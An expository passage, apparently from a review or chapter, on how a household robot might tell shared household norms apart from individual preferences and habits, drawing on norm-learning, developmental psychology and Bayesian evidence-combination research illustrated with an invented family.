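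In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) proposed learning norms from people who comply with them. The observer works out what someone is trying to achieve, generates every other plan that would achieve it, and compares those with the plan the person chose. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, there may be a ban on going through London. In the basic version, the observer permanently rules out a prohibition on anything it sees someone do, so one lapse by Chloe would erase the shoe rule. Oren and Meneguzzi's extended version tolerates violations, but Cranefield and colleagues, who had already built on the method in 2016, found that this version needs too much memory for any reasonably large problem.

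Avoidance is better evidence when it is inconvenient, as when Ana puts down heavy shopping to take off her shoes. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes a learner that combines such evidence across people. It assumes that people have their own desires but may share a set of norms. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all stop to take off their shoes, even though one is hungry, one is late and one is carrying a cake, a single shared rule explains all three delays.

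They tested this in a simulated orchard with no sanctions. One learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and chose among 68 possible rules. Within 300 steps it acquired 83% of the real norms, whereas learners that adjust their behaviour by trial and error need millions. But only 32% of the rules it adopted were real norms. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, that figure fell to 6%.

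Some of the false rules came from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Regular cleaning kept the river's pollution from ever exceeding 55%, so the learner concluded that nobody may move when it does. A robot might likewise decide that the family forbids eating in the kitchen at 4 a.m., when everyone is asleep. Before inferring a ban, it should check whether anyone had a reason to do the supposedly forbidden thing.

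The learner also underrated a real obligation because it was hard to meet. Farmers had to pay the agents who cleaned the river, but they often failed because they had to chase after the agents to do it. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in the rule was only 0.4. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that whoever finishes the milk buys more, but the shop is usually shut by then. Their behaviour alone would suggest that there is no rule, but hearing one of them say "Sorry, the shop was shut" would be evidence of one. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that sanctions can be evidence of a norm as well as a motive to follow it, although their experiments didn't include sanctions.

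Role norms are harder to learn this way because fewer people follow them. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents with newcomers over three generations, a ban that applied to everybody survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. The groups forgot the obligations of particular roles, and did not reliably keep them even when agents lived for 600 steps. The researchers think the way agents switched between possible norms also contributed, since an agent could abandon an obligation halfway through. On weekdays, the robot may have only Ben to learn the hob rule from, until Chloe cooks and he calls her back to the kitchen to wipe up.

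### Complaints with no norm behind them

Ana may snap at Chloe about her shoes because the boiler has just broken. The robot can check whether the same behaviour draws a comment on ordinary days, and whether Ana later says she overreacted. It should give one complaint on a bad day much less weight than the same complaint made on three calm days.

Self-interest is harder to detect because the critic may present it as a rule. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, agents could zap each other, and the researchers suspected that some early "norms" amounted to zapping anyone who might compete for a berry. Ben may want the hot water for himself and tell Chloe that nobody showers before seven. He is more likely to be enforcing a rule if he also objects when he has already showered, or apologises when he showers early himself.

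Differences in power affect who complains. Parents correct children more freely than children correct parents, and a live-in carer or a lodger may keep quiet to avoid trouble. In an invented example, Ana comments on 80% of the norm violations she sees and complains 30% of the time when no norm is involved. Chloe comments on 5% of the violations she sees and complains only 0.5% of the time when no norm is involved.

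| | Ratio for a complaint | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7 | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |
| Chloe | 0.05 / 0.005 = 10 | 0.95 / 0.995 = 0.95 |

Chloe rarely complains, so a complaint from her is stronger evidence than one from Ana, who complains often. For the same reason, Chloe's silence shows almost nothing. A robot that assumed everyone complains at the same rate would base its view of the household on Ana's complaints and treat Chloe's silence as consent.

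Cranefield and colleagues suggest weighting sanctions by trust, with less weight for an agent that often accuses trustworthy agents and more for one that accuses untrustworthy agents. In a family, this could make the imbalance worse. If the robot trusts Ana and Ben to keep the rules, it will discount Chloe whenever she points out that they have phones at the table, even if she is right. Estimating how readily each person speaks up, and asking the quiet ones directly, would be safer.

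### When the robot is the one corrected

A household robot is a newcomer, and newcomers break rules that residents follow without thinking, so many of the sanctions it sees will be aimed at its own mistakes. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns from such corrections. In their example, a cleaning robot picks up a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot who owns the mug and not to pick it up, and has implied a general rule by giving Casey's ownership as the reason.

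The system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of what it may do with particular objects, and a set of general rules such as "don't throw away anything that someone owns". To form a rule, it looks for conditions that cover the forbidden cases but not the permitted ones. If someone states a rule, the system may narrow that rule but does not widen it. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but the researchers argue that it almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

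A prohibition can therefore change what the robot believes about an object or what it believes about the rules. If the current rules conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people have given, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and reconsiders who owns the object:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 25% probability to an old mug belonging to Ana and 75% to nobody owning it. Its only relevant rule is not to throw away owned things. When Ben tells it not to throw the mug away, it concludes that the mug is certainly Ana's, because nothing else would explain the ban. Now suppose it also has a rule against throwing away repairable things, and assigns a 50% probability to the mug being repairable, independent of who owns it. The probability of a ban is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so Ben's instruction raises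 the probability that Ana owns the mug only to 0.25 / 0.625, or 40%.

The researchers tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, five belonging to each of three people and five to nobody. It had to throw away every block it was allowed to, while learning the rules from corrections. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed. In a separate test, where the system was told who owned what, its rules correctly predicted 99.5% of permissions after rulings on every block and 78.7% after rulings on a quarter of them.

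If Ana says "Stop, that's mine" when a household robot moves a mug, the robot can be fairly sure that she owns the mug and that it shouldn't move it. Her reason also suggests that the robot should be careful with her other things. But to extend the rule to Ben's and Chloe's belongings, it needs corrections about those too, or an explicit instruction.

A rule that binds the robot may not bind other people. Tan and colleagues' system learns only norms for its own actions, so it would never conclude that Ben must leave Ana's mug alone. Ana might have stopped the robot because she doesn't trust its grip, and she might be happy for Ben to move the mug. The robot would have better evidence of a household norm if Ana said the same thing to Ben and he apologised, or if Chloe stopped him while Ana was out.

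The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real robot, which stopped throwing away a block when a user said it was his. When a second person told it to throw the block away, the robot apologised and refused. The second person then claimed the block belonged only to him, and the robot threw it out. A household robot should ask Ana before it throws away her mug on a visitor's word.

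## What do people's words and reasons reveal?

Ana could tell the robot "I like shoes off in here" or "We take our shoes off here". Neither sentence contains "must" or "rule", but the "we" in the second suggests it applies to Chloe and the plumber too. A robot that can follow conversation can use this difference. It can also ask for reasons, and learn things it might otherwise wait years to see, such as who may grant an exception. But people choose their words loosely, and the reasons they give aren't always the real ones.

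### "We always" and "I feel like"

Li and colleagues tested whether wording alone changes what young children do. They invited 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party at Duke University. A host gave each child a blue sticker, announced "We are Duke!", and asked which plate, cup, tea or snack the child felt like using. The child then watched a recording, made to look like a live video call, in which either an adult or a six-year-old girl turned down three of the options and picked an unappealing one, such as the vegetables.

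For two of the four items, the speaker said "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack" (or cup, and so on). For the other two, the speaker said "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack". Children scored a point each time they gave up their own choice for the speaker's. They averaged 0.56 out of 2 after "we always" and 0.37 after "I feel like" (p = 0.02), so the wording changed about one choice in ten.

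The effect is small, but the researchers had deliberately left out words such as "should" and "rule", and conforming meant choosing asparagus over a doughnut. The children also conformed more to "we always" when the speaker was a child, which suggests that they weren't just obeying adults. However, the adult host repeated what the speaker had said, and a three-year-old may see a six-year-old as an authority.

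The two sentences differed in four ways:

- the group they mentioned ("tea parties at Duke" or "my tea party")
- the subject ("we" or "I")
- the time ("always" or "today")
- whether they referred to a kind of thing or a single thing ("this kind of snack" or "this snack")

Li and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered, and people mix them at home. "I always have the blue mug" combines "always" with "I" and describes one person's routine. "We're eating in the garden today" combines "we" with "today" and describes a plan. A robot that treated "always" or "we" as the sign of a norm would misread one of these sentences.

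The experiment also studied how listeners respond to "we always", whereas the robot needs to know how speakers choose their words. It shows that children take the phrase as a reason to conform, but it doesn't show that people use it only when there is a norm.

### "You" meaning anyone

English speakers often use "you" to mean people in general, as in "you carry an umbrella in the rain". Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2018), in *That's how “you” do it*, tested whether children use this generic "you" for norms in particular. They asked 132 children aged 3 to 10 either what "you do with bikes" or what "you like to do with bikes". Children asked about the usual practice more often replied with "you" ("You ride them"), and those asked about their likes more often replied with "I". The same pattern appeared when parents talked about things such as books with 28 children aged 2 to 4.

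In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (2014), Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello gave groups of three 5-year-olds a task without adult guidance. The children made up their own norms for how to play, and used more generic and objective language when they taught them to newcomers.

Listeners tend to take the generic "you" as a sign that an action is the correct one. In *Linguistic Shifts*, Orvell (2019) asked 102 adults to imagine a foreign land full of unfamiliar objects, where some people used the objects properly and others were being silly. One inhabitant might say "You look through a snegg" and another "I'm blowing through a snegg". The adults took the "you" version as correct 62.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The verbs differed as well as the pronouns, so "you" may not explain the whole effect. In *Learning the rules of the game*, Orvell, Elli and colleagues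 (2022) found that 146 children aged 4 to 9 also tended to treat actions described with "you" or "we" as correct.

These listeners knew, or had good reason to think, that there was a right way to do things. A household robot doesn't have that information, so it needs to estimate how much more often people use generic wording for norms than for preferences. *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* (Salvador, Orvell and colleagues, 2022) provides the figures for this estimate. The researchers asked Spanish speakers questions such as how they celebrate a birthday, after prompting them to think about either what people should do or what they themselves liked. Spanish speakers can leave out the pronoun "you", and the researchers asked the questions both with and without it. The last column in the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is the share of answers about norms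 that were generic divided by the share of answers about preferences that were generic.

| Form of the question | Generic answers about norms | Generic answers about preferences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pronoun "you" | 16% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Without the pronoun | 55% | 38% | 1.4 |

A generic answer is therefore only weak evidence of a norm. Leaving one pronoun out of the question also more than tripled the share of generic answers about norms, so the form of the robot's question can affect the answer more than its subject does. Languages also differ. In a version of the foreign-land task, Spanish speakers chose the action described with the impersonal "se" 78% of the time, but chose the one described with the informal "tú" no more often than chance.

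People also say "you" when they are talking about themselves. In earlier work that Orvell summarises, 46% of adults used the generic "you" when they tried to find meaning in a bad experience of their own. If Ana says "You need your own mug first thing in the morning", she is stating a preference as if it were a general rule. The robot should take account of how each person usually talks. If Ana says "you" and "we" about everything from bin day to her taste in marmalade, the robot can infer little when she uses these words about shoes. It should give more weight to a "we" from Ben if he nearly always says "I".

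### What kind of reason people give

When Ana asks the robot not to run the dishwasher after ten at night, what the robot should do depends on her reason. If the noise wakes Chloe, the robot can run the dishwasher when Chloe is staying with a friend, but it should also avoid using the blender while she is asleep. If Ana just likes a quiet kitchen, the robot can run the dishwasher when she is out. If the landlord forbids it, Ana can't make an exception. And if she says "that's just when we close the kitchen", the time is a convention, which the family could move to eleven.

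Social domain theory, a tradition in developmental psychology, sorts people's reasons into moral, conventional and personal ones. Elliot Turiel set it out in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), and Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana did much to extend it. Turiel argued that children distinguish from early on between morality, which concerns harm, fairness and rights, and conventions, which coordinate a group and could have been different. Nucci added a personal domain of things that mainly affect the person doing them, such as choosing one's friends. People justify moral judgements by pointing to someone who gets hurt or loses out, conventional ones by pointing to custom or to whoever made the rule, and personal ones by saying that it's up to them.

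Because people can be vague about their reasons, researchers in this tradition also ask whether an act would be all right if a parent allowed it, or in another family, or at a school with no rule about it. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Smetana found that preschoolers were more likely to say hitting would be wrong even without a rule than to say the same of leaving toys in the wrong place. In *Conceptions of Personal Issues* (1981), Nucci asked which acts should be the person's own business. The table gives the answers the theory would predict in Ana and Ben's home.

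| | Chloe pushes her little cousin | Chloe wears shoes on the carpet | Ana moves her own mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right if a parent allowed it? | No | Yes | Yes, but she needs no permission |
| All right in another family? | No | Yes, if they don't mind | Yes |
| The person's own business? | No | No | Yes |

Of the three questions, only the one about whose business it is separates a household norm from a preference. The questions about parents and other families get much the same answers for the carpet as for the mug, because Turiel's colleagues designed them to separate morality from convention. They are still useful once the robot knows it is dealing with a norm, because they bear on who has the authority to waive it. Ana and Ben can suspend the shoe rule for a party, but they can't make it all right to push a small child. None of the three questions identifies a habit. Ben's hall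 light would get the same answers as the mug, since the theory classifies acts by what people think of them and a habit may involve no thought at all.

Parents seem to talk about these domains differently without prompting. In *Social Interactions in the Home and the Development of Young Children's Conceptions of the Personal* (1995), Nucci and Elsa Weber observed mothers at home with their 3- and 4-year-olds. The mothers tended to give direct instructions about moral and conventional matters but offer choices about personal ones. If Ben says "Do you want the red cup or the green one?", the robot can infer that the choice of cup is up to the child.

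### Do the domains stay separate?

A robot that sorted reasons this way would need categories that work in more than one culture. In *How U.S. and Chinese children talk about personal, moral and conventional choices*, Zhao and Kushnir (2019) gave 62 children aged five to seven in the United States and China pictures of a character about to make a decision, along with two possible outcomes. The children made up stories about choosing a toy, sharing or stealing, and how to use an artefact.

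In both countries, children told the toy stories in terms of wanting and liking. When they talked about sharing or stealing, they combined desires with judgements of good and bad. When they talked about the artefact, which stood for convention, American children said more about what the character thought or wanted, while Chinese children said more about whether the action was good or bad. So "she wants to use it that way" from one child and "that's the wrong way" from another may describe the same convention. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a robot trained mostly on American speech could mistake a convention for a preference, or mistake a family's talk of right and wrong ways to follow conventions for moral judgement.

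Other researchers doubt that the domains are separate. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. Many of them treated rules about food and dress as binding on everyone and impossible to change. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people may share an idea of harm but disagree about what causes it. For example, some interviewees thought that a widow who ate fish would offend her dead husband's spirit, which would make the act harmful to him.

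That reply works less well when people agree that there is no victim. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as cleaning a bathroom with an old national flag. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said that such acts were wrong everywhere, even though they didn't think the acts hurt anybody. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), Shaun Nichols asked about a dinner guest who spits into his own glass of water before drinking it. People tended to say that this apparent breach of table manners would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it, which Nichols attributed to disgust.

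Household rules often involve dirt and food, so this objection matters for a robot. If Ana says that shoes on a carpet are disgusting in anyone's house, her answers to the test questions will match those for pushing a child, although she may not think that anyone gets hurt. The robot can still conclude that she regards the rule as more than her own taste, but not that the neighbours are doing wrong or that Ben would agree with her. It would be safer for the robot to store each answer separately than to store a single label such as "moral".

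### Asking while someone is busy

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses what to ask people about their belongings while they handle them. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, and the program follows the largest object it can reliably identify. It looks up household tasks that might involve the object, then uses the language model GPT-5 to work out what it would need to know about this particular person. For each possible question, the model generates two different answers and describes how each would change what the robot does. If the answers would make no difference, it drops the question.

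The program also drops anything it already has an answer for. It then gives each remaining gap two scores from 0 to 2, one for how closely it relates to what the person is doing and one for how useful an answer would be, and multiplies them. Suppose Ana is drinking coffee from her mug. With invented scores, what she usually drinks from it might get 2 × 2 = 4, where it goes afterwards 1 × 2 = 2, and whether guests may use it 0 × 2 = 0. The program asks "What do you usually drink from this cup?" It never asks a question that scores 0, so it could ask about guests only at a more relevant moment.

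Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects in a simulated home to compare this approach with two alternatives. In one, participants decided what to teach the robot, and in the other, the robot saved its questions until the tidying was over. Participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7.

| | Users decide what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
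| Having to reconstruct what they were doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions, and the evidence on interruption was only tentative. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred being asked during the task. One said that the use and usual place of an object were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". This is a good reason for a robot to ask, because people are at least as likely to leave household norms unsaid.

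The study didn't measure whether what the system learned was correct. Another participant complained that the robot said it had remembered the answer but not what it had remembered. If a robot replied, "So nobody but you uses this mug?", Ana could say that Ben may use it too, as long as he washes it.

EgoAsk does record whom an answer concerns, who may not be the speaker, and keeps qualifiers such as "only" and "today". It can also store whether other people may use an object, which comes close to the norm that protects Ana's mug. But the researchers designed it for facts and preferences about individual people, and it has no separate entry for who else must follow a rule. Its scoring would probably give an answer about whether Chloe has to take her shoes off little or no credit for usefulness, because the answer doesn't affect which object the robot picks up or what it does with it.

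### Turning a conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which asks most of its questions before the work starts. A language model reads a small set of example requests, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", and the possible responses to them. It looks for differences between the responses that the conversation hasn't settled yet, such as hot or cold and sweet or plain, and asks about one of them. When it judges that it has enough information, or has used up its questions, it writes a numbered list of rules.

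The system then checks how often its choices match what the user wanted. It considers asking the user again when accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, and adopts a revised rule only if it would have done at least as well as the old one on the decisions since the last revision. In a test with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers, the system accepted 8 of 33 proposed revisions.

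On three sets of household tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for the same language models with no information about the user. In a study with 30 people, it scored 84% on familiar kinds of kitchen task, while GATE, which keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules, scored 70%. On unfamiliar kinds, the two were close, at 87% and 85%. Nearly all participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

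The way CLIPR words those rules is a problem in a shared home. When a participant said "Cold, always" about drinks, CLIPR recorded "Always serve drinks cold", which leaves out the person and reads like a rule for everyone. Hyk and Saisubramanian showed that one language model can use rules another has learned, but nothing in this list would indicate to the second model that the rule came from Ana and that Ben likes his tea hot.

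The tests could not expose this problem. In two of the three sets of tasks, the original human answers conflicted because people wanted different things, so the researchers replaced them with the answers of a single invented user. That was reasonable for measuring whether a system can learn one person's tastes. In a family, though, conflicting answers are some of the best evidence that the robot is dealing with preferences.

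### Three questions about the shoes

Suppose the robot can ask Ana one question about taking her shoes off. The table shows typical answers under each explanation, including a version in which the parents set the shoe rule for Chloe.

| | "Do you like this?" | "Should Chloe do it too?" | "Who could make an exception?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household norm | Yes or no | "Yes, we all do" | "We'd have to agree" |
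| Parents' rule for Chloe | Yes or no | "Yes" | "Ben or I could" |
| Ana's preference | "Yes" | "That's up to her" | "It's only me, I can do as I like" |
| Ana's habit | "I've never thought about it" | "That's up to her" | "An exception to what?" |

"Do you like this?" is a natural question for a robot to ask, and the answer can separate a preference from a habit. But it can't show whether a norm exists, because people can like or dislike a norm. A robot that asks only this question will fill its memory with preferences, because people will only tell it what they like or dislike.

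A robot can ask Ana "Should Chloe do it too?" to find out whether a practice applies to other people. Her answer separates norms from preferences and habits, unless she has a preference about what other people do. If she likes a clean floor, she may well answer "Yes, I wish she would", and a robot that hears only the "yes" will store a rule that Chloe has never accepted. The robot also can't tell from a "yes" whether everyone shares the rule or the parents have made it for Chloe.

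"Who could make an exception?" does distinguish those two, and it usually identifies Ana's wish as well, since she will probably admit that Chloe doesn't need her permission. But the question presupposes a rule, so Ana might answer about one she had never thought of until the robot mentioned it. To prevent this kind of mistake, EgoAsk instructs its language model not to ask questions that assume an unconfirmed fact, such as "Why do you only use it for water?" The robot should therefore ask about exceptions only after someone has said that other people ought to do the same. If Ana says that it's up to Chloe, the robot can instead ask Ana whether she likes having her own shoes off, to find out whether this is a preference or a habit.

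It also matters whom the robot asks. Suppose Ana would say "yes" when asked whether Chloe ought to take her shoes off 95% of the time if there were a norm, and 40% of the time if Ana only liked clean floors. Her "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If Chloe, asked the same question on her own, would say "yes" 80% of the time with a norm and 10% of the time without one, her "yes" has a ratio of 8 and is stronger evidence of a norm. These numbers are invented, but the person who has to put up with a rule has less reason to imagine one. This fits Hart's account, because he looked for acceptance among the people a rule binds.

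### Answers that sound better than they are

People may state a preference as a rule because a rule is harder to refuse. "We don't put wooden spoons in the dishwasher" can mean that Ana doesn't do it and would like Ben to stop. She may say this honestly, assuming that everyone agrees with her. The robot can ask Ben whether he knows of the rule, preferably without quoting Ana. If he has never heard of it, it is Ana's preference rather than a shared norm.

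Reasons can be unreliable even when people are sincere. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked shoppers to choose between two jams and then taste their favourite again. The researchers had secretly switched the jams, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they liked a jam they had just turned down.

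People are especially likely to give the wrong reasons for their habits. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood (2022) followed 112 students' coffee drinking. The strength of a student's habit predicted coffee drinking at least as well as inner states such as tiredness did, but the students' explanations emphasised the inner states. So if the robot asks Ben why he leaves the hall light on, he is unlikely to say that it's a habit, and may sincerely answer that it puts off burglars.

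The robot can test that reason by checking whether Ben does the other things it would lead him to do. Someone worried about burglars would leave a light on when the family goes away for the weekend. If Ben turns everything off before a holiday and leaves the hall light on only when he goes up to bed, that worry probably doesn't explain much of the habit. The robot still can't be sure, since he may simply forget when he is packing. It might do better to ask "Would you like me to turn the hall light off when you've gone up?", which Ben can answer without knowing why he leaves it on.

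Honest residents can also disagree about whether a rule exists. Smetana (1989), in *Adolescents' and Parents' Reasoning about Actual Family Conflict*, interviewed 10- to 18-year-olds and their parents about their conflicts, which were mostly over everyday matters such as chores. The parents tended to justify their side by convention, while their children tended to say that the matter was their own business. Similarly, Ana may tell the robot that nobody keeps dishes in bedrooms, while Chloe, who doesn't think the dishes are a household matter, says that it's her room.

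Averaging their answers, or keeping only the latest one, would hide this. The robot should ask each person separately, as Beck did with Wood's family in Raleigh, and store each answer in that person's own words. Chloe may agree with her mother at dinner but say something different when the robot asks her alone. She may not want her mother to know, so the robot shouldn't repeat her private answer at the table.

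## How can the evidence be combined into one judgement?

The robot now has several kinds of evidence about the shoes. It watched Ana take hers off for a month, it saw Ben and Chloe do the same when they came home, and this afternoon it heard Chloe tell a guest to go back to the mat. No single observation settles whether the household has a norm, but together they might. Bayes' rule is the standard way to add them up:

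P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / Σ P(e | k) × P(k)

Here *h* is one explanation and *e* is a new observation. The prior, P(h), is the probability the robot assigned to the explanation before the observation. The likelihood, P(e | h), is how probable the observation would be if the explanation were true. The posterior, P(h | e), is the probability of the explanation after the observation. The sum runs over all the explanations *k* the robot is considering, so the posteriors add up to 1.

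The rule requires that exactly one explanation be true, but Ana could be following a norm, acting out of habit and enjoying a clean floor at the same time. The robot can avoid this problem by defining the explanations so that they don't overlap. "Norm" means the household has a norm, whatever else is true of Ana. "Preference" means there is no norm but Ana wants her shoes off. "Habit" means there is no norm and she has no particular wish either way.

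### The shoes, step by step

All the numbers in this example are invented. The probabilities in the second row come from the agreement formula, which gives 0.9² for two people who follow a norm and 0.5² for two people who happen to do the same thing without one.

| | Norm | Preference | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Chance that Ben and Chloe both take their shoes off | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
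| **Posterior after seeing them** | **0.58** | **0.24** | **0.18** |
| Chance that Chloe corrects a guest | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Posterior after hearing her** | **0.89** | **0.09** | **0.01** |

To get the first posterior, the robot multiplies each prior by the probability below it, which gives 0.243, 0.100 and 0.075. It then divides 0.243 by the sum of all three, 0.418, to get 0.58. It uses the posteriors as the priors for the next observation.

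Ben and Chloe's behaviour raises the probability of a norm but doesn't help the robot choose between a preference and a habit, whose probabilities stay in the ratio of 4 to 3. Chloe's correction favours a preference over a habit, because she might defend something her mother cares about but has little reason to defend a routine that nobody cares about. The table leaves out Ana's thirty evenings because all three explanations predict them equally well, so including them would multiply every column by the same number and leave the relative probabilities unchanged.

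### Different starting points

A robot that has worked in homes where hardly anyone minds shoes would start with a lower prior for a norm. The table gives the probabilities of a norm, a preference and a habit, in that order, for three robots that make the same observations.

| Prior | After Ben and Chloe conform | After Chloe's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.43 / 0.06 |
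| 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.89 / 0.09 / 0.01 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.02 / under 0.01 |

The same evidence leaves the first robot close to undecided and the third nearly convinced. If Chloe corrects a different guest on another day, the three robots' probabilities of a norm rise to 0.82, 0.97 and 0.99, so the priors matter less as evidence comes in. But a household robot may wait months for a second correction, and until then its estimate depends heavily on its prior.

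An explanation the robot has left out has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Suppose a cousin's baby is staying for the week and crawling on the floor, so Ana has asked Chloe to keep guests' shoes off the carpet. The robot would hear Chloe's correction and become more confident of a permanent norm, because that is the best explanation on its list. If the robot reserved some probability for "something else", it would at least take longer to reach 0.89.

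### Counting the same evidence twice

The robot can multiply the likelihoods of its observations only if the observations are independent given the explanation, and in a family they often aren't. If Ben and Chloe would each copy Ana 80% of the time even without a norm, as in the earlier example of the chairs, they are as likely to take their shoes off without a norm as with one. Their agreement is then no evidence for a norm, and after Chloe's correction the probability of a norm is 0.72 instead of 0.89.

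Chloe also appears twice in the evidence, since she takes her own shoes off and then corrects the guest. If she takes her shoes off because she shares her mother's taste for clean floors, she is more likely to correct the guest for the same reason. If we raise her chance of correcting a guest under "preference" from 0.10 to 0.25 and keep the rest of the first table the same, the final probability of a norm falls to 0.79.

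Hearsay causes a similar problem. Ben and Chloe may each tell the robot that the family doesn't wear shoes indoors. If each statement were three times as probable with a norm as without one, two independent statements would give a likelihood ratio of 9. But if both are only repeating what Ana told them, the ratio is nearer 3. The robot should therefore store how each person learned of a rule, if it can find out. People failed to make this distinction in the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, where participants were as confident in a conclusion when its supporters had all relied on one source as when they had relied on several.

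### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong tested whether people combine evidence about norms in roughly this way. In their scenarios, an actor breaks a possible norm, and a judge who sees this can object or say nothing. In one scenario, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey may ask Bailey to return it. In another, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy may ask Avery to pick it up.

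The researchers compared three accounts of how a norm might affect the two characters:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. Bailey might want to return the tray because of the norm, or return it reluctantly.
- In the joint-effect model, desires don't depend on the norm, but both influence what people do. Tan and Ong liken this to Kant's separation of desire and duty.
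- In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing desires, as in Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups for each scenario. Four groups gave the estimates needed for the calculation, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. The fifth group judged how likely the norm and the desires were after learning what the characters had done. Tan and Ong put the four groups' estimates into each model, applied Bayes' rule, and correlated the results with the fifth group's average judgements. They also tried versions without the norm or without the desires.

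| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both scenarios, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the actor broke it, and more likely again if the judge then objected. They used one character's reaction to reinterpret another's behaviour, as the robot does when Chloe corrects a guest.

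The tray results are puzzling. Participants thought that people were more likely to want to return trays if there was a norm, which contradicts the joint-effect model. They also thought that, of two people with the same desire, the one under a norm was more likely to act, which contradicts desire mediation. Yet both models predicted the final judgements better than the fully connected model, and a model with no norm did as well as the fully connected one.

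Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed so much in their estimates that the averages hid which model each person was using. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were also already sure that the norm existed. Each model had to predict only four kinds of average judgement, so high correlations were fairly easy to get. The study is good evidence that people take both norms and desires into account, but weak evidence about how they think the two are connected.

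The litter scenario shows why the connection could matter to a robot. When Avery dropped the paper, the desire-mediation model attributed this to Avery's desires and left the probability of the norm too high. A robot built on that model would see Chloe walk across the carpet in her trainers, conclude that she didn't feel like taking them off, and hardly reconsider whether there was a rule.

*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an unfamiliar norm because familiar ones made it hard to see people learn. Participants watched animated groups of cartoon characters, some of whom moved in straight lines. In the third experiment, 32 people estimated the probability that the group had a norm and that its members wanted to move in straight lines.

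| Share of characters moving in straight lines | Norm | Desire |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Before watching, participants had put the norm at about 0.5. Agreement then raised both estimates, but it raised the norm estimate much more. This time the model in which desires don't depend on norms fit best, with a modest lead over the fully connected model, which came second. Desire mediation didn't predict the judgements at all. The results may differ from those in the litter scenario because nobody has grown up with a rule about moving in straight lines, so participants had no reason to think the characters had come to want to move that way.

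Participants reached 0.85 confidence that there was a norm without seeing anyone object to anything. By the agreement formula, that much confidence is reasonable only if groups without a norm would rarely all move in straight lines. A robot trained to match human judgements would learn to infer norms from regular behaviour just as readily.

### What a correction reveals about the critic

In the shoes table, Chloe's correction is four times as probable with a norm as with a preference, assuming she has nothing against the guest. Suppose there is an even chance that she dislikes him and that, if she does, she would correct him 60% of the time with a norm and 50% of the time with a preference. Averaging over both possibilities gives a 50% chance of correction with a norm and 30% with a preference, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.7.

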